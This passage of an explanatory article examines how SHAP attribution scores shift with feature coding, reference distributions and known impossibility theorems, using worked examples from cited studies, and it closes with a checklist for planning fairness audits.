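Reducing race to one category against all others always lowered its average SHAP value. When race was coded as White or non-White, the average fell only slightly, but race was the top variable for far fewer people. When it was coded as Asian or non-Asian, the average fell a lot, but race had higher SHAP values than before among the few people for whom it still ranked first. Hwang and colleagues also report that merging the White category with either the Black or the Asian category can reduce the importance of race to nearly zero.

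These lower scores may be correct, because each coding had its own model. A model that receives White and Black people as one category makes less direct use of race, though it may still produce unequal outcomes through proxies. Retraining alone can also change scores, and Hwang and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between training runs with the same coding.

In one example, the model stayed fixed while one person's age in the income data was replaced with the median of one of 12 age bands. Age dropped from first to fifth in the importance ranking, and the size of its SHAP value fell from 0.99 to 0.37.

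The paper gives no figures on how often the retrained models agreed with the original. In separate tests with a fixed model, it checks whether the SHAP values for the recoded inputs still add up to the original predicted class. They did for at least 88% of people after recoding age and 98% after recoding race. This check is weak because the sum can stay on the same side of the cut-off even when the individual SHAP values change a great deal.

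### How grouping changes a score

Suppose a lender's model gives one point per year of age plus 24 points for a degree, and approves anyone with at least 50 points. The lender has records for ten people: 30-year-old Ann, five people aged 40 and four aged 60. Five of the ten have degrees, but Ann does not. Because the model is linear, a person's SHAP value for a variable under marginal removal is their points for that variable minus the average points for it.

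The lender then groups ages into "under 50" and "50 or over" and replaces each age with the median of its band (40 or 60), without changing the model.

| | Exact age | Two bands |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's age as entered | 30 | 40 |
| Average age as entered | 47 | 48 |
| Ann's SHAP value for age | −17 | −8 |
| Ann's SHAP value for education | −12 | −12 |
| Ann's total points | 30 | 40 |
| Mean absolute SHAP of age, all ten people | 10.4 | 9.6 |

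The lender rejects Ann under both codings, but the main reason changes from age to education because being 30 is unusual among these ten people and being under 50 is common. The overall ranking stays the same, since education has a mean absolute SHAP value of 12 either way.

Merging categories can cancel out their effects. Suppose a model predicts high income from group membership alone, using the actual share of high earners in each group. Group A is 60% of the population and has a high-income rate of 40%, B is 20% with a rate of 20%, and C is 20% with a rate of 50%. The overall rate is 38%. When groups are merged, the retrained model uses their combined rate.

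| Coding | SHAP value for a member of B | Mean absolute SHAP of group |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C separate | −18 points | 7.2 points |
| A and B merged | −3 points | 4.8 points |
| B and C merged | −3 points | 2.4 points |
| A and C merged | −18 points | 7.2 points |

The last merger changes neither number because A and C are both above the overall rate. The other two mergers each combine a group above that rate with one below it.

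### The same model with different age bands

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, separated the effect of coding from those of retraining and randomness in the computation. Patel trained a random forest on the Adult census data, kept it fixed, grouped ages into three, five or ten bands, and replaced each age with the midpoint of its band. With three bands of about equal numbers of people, every age from 44 to 90 became 67. Patel then used KernelSHAP to explain the predictions for the same 120 people under every coding.

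Across the six codings, the change in age's SHAP value was typically 2.4 to 59 times as large as the change from rerunning KernelSHAP with a different random seed. The predicted class changed for only 0.8% to 5.8% of people, and the AUC fell from 0.914 to no lower than 0.910. Depending on the coding, 45% to 94% of people had a large change in age's SHAP value but the same predicted class, so an auditor who compares only the predictions would miss these changes.

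The rankings hardly changed, however. The typical correlation between a person's rankings before and after was above 0.979, where 1 means identical, and the top three variables usually stayed the same. Patel ranked 12 whole variables instead of the model's 106 columns, which may partly explain why the results differ from those of Hwang and colleagues. The data, the type of model and the retraining also differed.

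Patel also proves that, for KernelSHAP with a fixed model, banding age gives the same scores as explaining the original model for a person of a different age, relative to reference people whose ages have also changed. Ann's score of −8 is therefore the correct SHAP value for a 40-year-old in a population of 40- and 60-year-olds, but it does not explain how the model treats a 30-year-old.

### Intervals take the coding as given

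A bootstrap resamples people, and sometimes refits the model, but it uses the same columns in every repetition, so its intervals don't include the effect of choosing a different coding. If the lender had a million records with the same mix of people, the interval for Ann's age score would be very narrow under either coding, but it would lie around −17 with exact ages and around −8 with age bands. Rank intervals like those for the bike model have the same limitation, so more data can make two analysts who code the columns differently more certain of different rankings.

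An analyst can repeat the whole calculation under several reasonable codings and report the lowest and highest scores. This range is not a confidence interval, because the codings are not a random sample.

### The choice of reference distribution

SHAP also needs a reference distribution, the population that supplies the missing values. If the lender compared Ann with applicants whose average age was 35, her exact-age score would be −5 instead of −17. In *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning*, Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues (2024) compute the range of values a SHAP score can take when the analyst knows only that the distribution lies within a given region.

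In one example, a classifier accepts a case if at most one of three yes/no variables, x, y and z, is "yes". In the case to explain, all three are "no". The variables are independent, and x and y are each "yes" in half the population.

| Share of population with z = yes | Score of z | Score of x and of y |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.08 | 0.15 |

A "no" on z helps the case more when "yes" is more common. If the analyst knows only that the share of "yes" is between 25% and 75%, the score of z can be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.25, and z can rank first or last.

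A SHAP score changes linearly with each share when the other shares are held fixed, so its extremes are always at corners of the region. Eight variables give 2⁸ = 256 corners to check, and each extra variable doubles that number. Cifuentes and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete even for a single decision tree, so no known method solves every case quickly.

They tried this on 20,640 housing records from California, with a decision tree that predicted whether house values were above average. To simulate uncertainty, they estimated each variable's share from five random samples and let it vary by up to one standard deviation on either side of the median estimate. Even when each sample contained 12.8% of the records, the full ranking depended on the distribution in 10 of the 20 cases. With samples of 6.4%, the top three depended on it in four cases.

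Two variables can have overlapping ranges and still have a definite order, because both scores depend on the same distribution. In one case, the range for housing age overlapped with those of three other variables, but housing age ranked above all three at every corner. The analyst should therefore look at the range of the difference between two scores.

The method so far covers only independent yes/no variables, and the regions have no stated probability of containing the true distribution. Cifuentes and colleagues also had to convert seven numerical variables to yes/no by splitting them at their averages, so their ranges leave out the effect of that coding.

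### What a low score proves

Suppose an auditor has settled the coding and the reference distribution, and age scores close to zero for one person. The auditor might conclude that a small change in age would not affect the prediction. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this does not follow. Their main theorem has these premises:

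- The scores have the efficiency property, and in an additive model each variable's score depends only on its own part of the model. SHAP meets both conditions.
- The variable can take a continuous range of values around the person's own, and some reference cases lie outside the neighbourhood the auditor is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the person with a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.
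- The auditor sees only the score and wants a rule that works for every model in the class.

A model with one variable shows why the theorem holds. Suppose half the reference cases are aged 30 and half are 70. The SHAP value for a 50-year-old is then the output at 50 minus the average of the outputs at 30 and 70. If the output is 10 at age 50 and 4 at both 30 and 70, the SHAP value is 6, whether the output rises, falls or stays flat between 45 and 55. Changing the outputs at 30 and 70 can produce any other SHAP value without affecting the model's behaviour near 50.

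No rule based on the score is therefore guaranteed to beat guessing. If a rule has at least an 80% chance of detecting every model that responds to small changes in age, it also has at least an 80% chance of wrongly flagging some model that does not. The same limit applies to rules for telling whether an increase in the variable would raise or lower the output.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and changed one variable at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost all of these tests. Simpler methods based on the model's slope near the input sometimes did much better on tabular data, but they often failed on images.

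The theorem does not apply to linear models, because their coefficients can be worked out from their SHAP values. It also does not apply to a yes/no variable for gender or race, because such a variable cannot change by a small amount. Finally, it concerns a score for one person, whereas most rankings average over many people.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' guarantee for averages over shuffled data, mentioned with the bike rentals, is weaker than it may appear. They prove that if a model's outputs lie between 0 and 1 and a variable's mean absolute SHAP is at most ε, some function without that variable differs from the model by a mean squared error of less than d²ε, where d is the number of variables. With eight variables and a score of 0.001, this bound is 0.064, which allows a root-mean-square difference of about 0.25. To guarantee a difference below 0.05, the score would have to be at most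 about 0.00004.

### Irrelevant variables with high scores

Counterexamples also exist for yes/no variables. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) shows how a variable that appears in no minimal rule guaranteeing the prediction can score higher than one that does.

One example is a decision tree with four binary variables. It outputs 1 if the first variable is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1, and 0 otherwise. For a person with four zeros, the first variable is irrelevant, because the output is 0 whatever its value as long as the other three are 0. But its SHAP value is 0.17, while each of the others has a value of −0.12. The first variable's value is the largest in absolute terms because learning that it is 0 doubles the expected output from 3/16 to 3/8.

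The first variable is "irrelevant" to this prediction, but the model uses it for other people, such as someone whose values are 0, 0, 0 and 1. An auditor would be right to conclude from the high score that the model uses the variable, but wrong to give the variable as the reason for this prediction.

The opposite error, a score of zero for a variable that affects the output, is more serious for an audit. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives the example of a model with two yes/no variables that outputs 1 whenever the first is 1. If the first is 0, it outputs 1.5 when the second is 1 and −0.5 when the second is 0. When both variables are 1, the first scores 0 and the second 0.25, although the first alone guarantees the output and changing it would raise the output to 1.5. The first variable's positive and negative contributions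 cancel out. If all four combinations are equally common, its mean absolute SHAP value is 0.25, so its influence would still be visible in a ranking over the whole population.

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no variables. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant variable outscored a relevant one for at least one combination of inputs. Across individual predictions, this happened 10% of the time, and an irrelevant variable had the highest score 0.16% of the time. These rates are calculated as if all functions and inputs were equally likely, so they don't predict how often trained models produce such errors.

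### Replies to the theorems

Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's rule but change the value function. A set of variables S is sufficient if fixing them at the person's values guarantees the prediction, and v(S) is 1 if S is sufficient and 0 if not. In the four-variable example, the first variable then scores 0 and the others ⅓ each. In the two-variable example, the first scores 1 and the second 0.

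The new scores are slow to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether a variable is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple kinds of classifier, so no score that separates relevant variables from irrelevant ones can be fast to compute in general. Létoffé and colleagues' software, nuSHAP, avoids this problem for complex models by checking sufficiency only on a sample of cases. For a logistic regression on the Adult data, the overlap between nuSHAP's top five variables and SHAP's was only 0.3 to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

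That disagreement does not show which ranking is more useful. Sufficiency is all or nothing, so a set that fixes the prediction for 99.9% of people counts as insufficient, just like one that fixes it for half. The sampled version also shares cohort Shapley's weakness with small cohorts, because a variable counts as sufficient by itself if no other sampled case has the person's exact value.

Another reply is to restrict the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it rules out some patterns of predictions on other cases that the explained prediction alone would allow. They prove that SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but informative if the tree's depth is limited enough. An auditor can therefore draw firmer conclusions from a SHAP value if they also know how complex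 the model can be.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly. In their example, an auditor asks whether a 5% change in any of ten inputs can change the output by more than 1%. If the output can never change faster than the inputs, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect such sensitivity over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. For a yes/no input such as gender, QII already queries the model this way.

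### What to fix before computing the scores

A party who wishes to conceal reliance on a sensitive attribute can make such explanations misleading. Honest analysts can also mislead themselves by trying several codings and keeping the one whose ranking looks most plausible. Hwang and colleagues call for audit rules to cover data engineering decisions, and Patel notes that analysts rarely record the coding alongside the explanation. An audit plan should set out the following before anyone sees the scores:

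- **The question.** Does the audit concern the model's direct use of an attribute, the information that attribute carries, or unequal outcomes? The plan should also name the exact version of the model.
- **The coding.** The plan should list the original categories of each sensitive attribute, any bands or mergers with the reasons for them, and the value that represents each band. It should state whether the model was trained on the same coding and how the analyst combines the scores of several columns into one.
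- **The populations.** The reference distribution and the explanation set can be different groups of people, and the plan should define both.
- **The score.** This includes the value function, the removal rule, the treatment of signs and the number of sampled sets.
- **The intervals.** For each interval, the plan should state what varies (the sampled sets, the people, the training data or the model) and what stays fixed.
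- **The alternatives.** The analyst should choose a few other reasonable codings and reference distributions in advance and publish the results for all of them.
- **The direct checks.** These include changing the sensitive entry while holding the others fixed, and comparing decisions and errors between groups in their original categories, even if the model uses merged ones.

If a problem in the data requires a change to the planned coding, such as a category with too few people for a stable estimate, the auditor should publish the reason and any scores already computed under the original coding.
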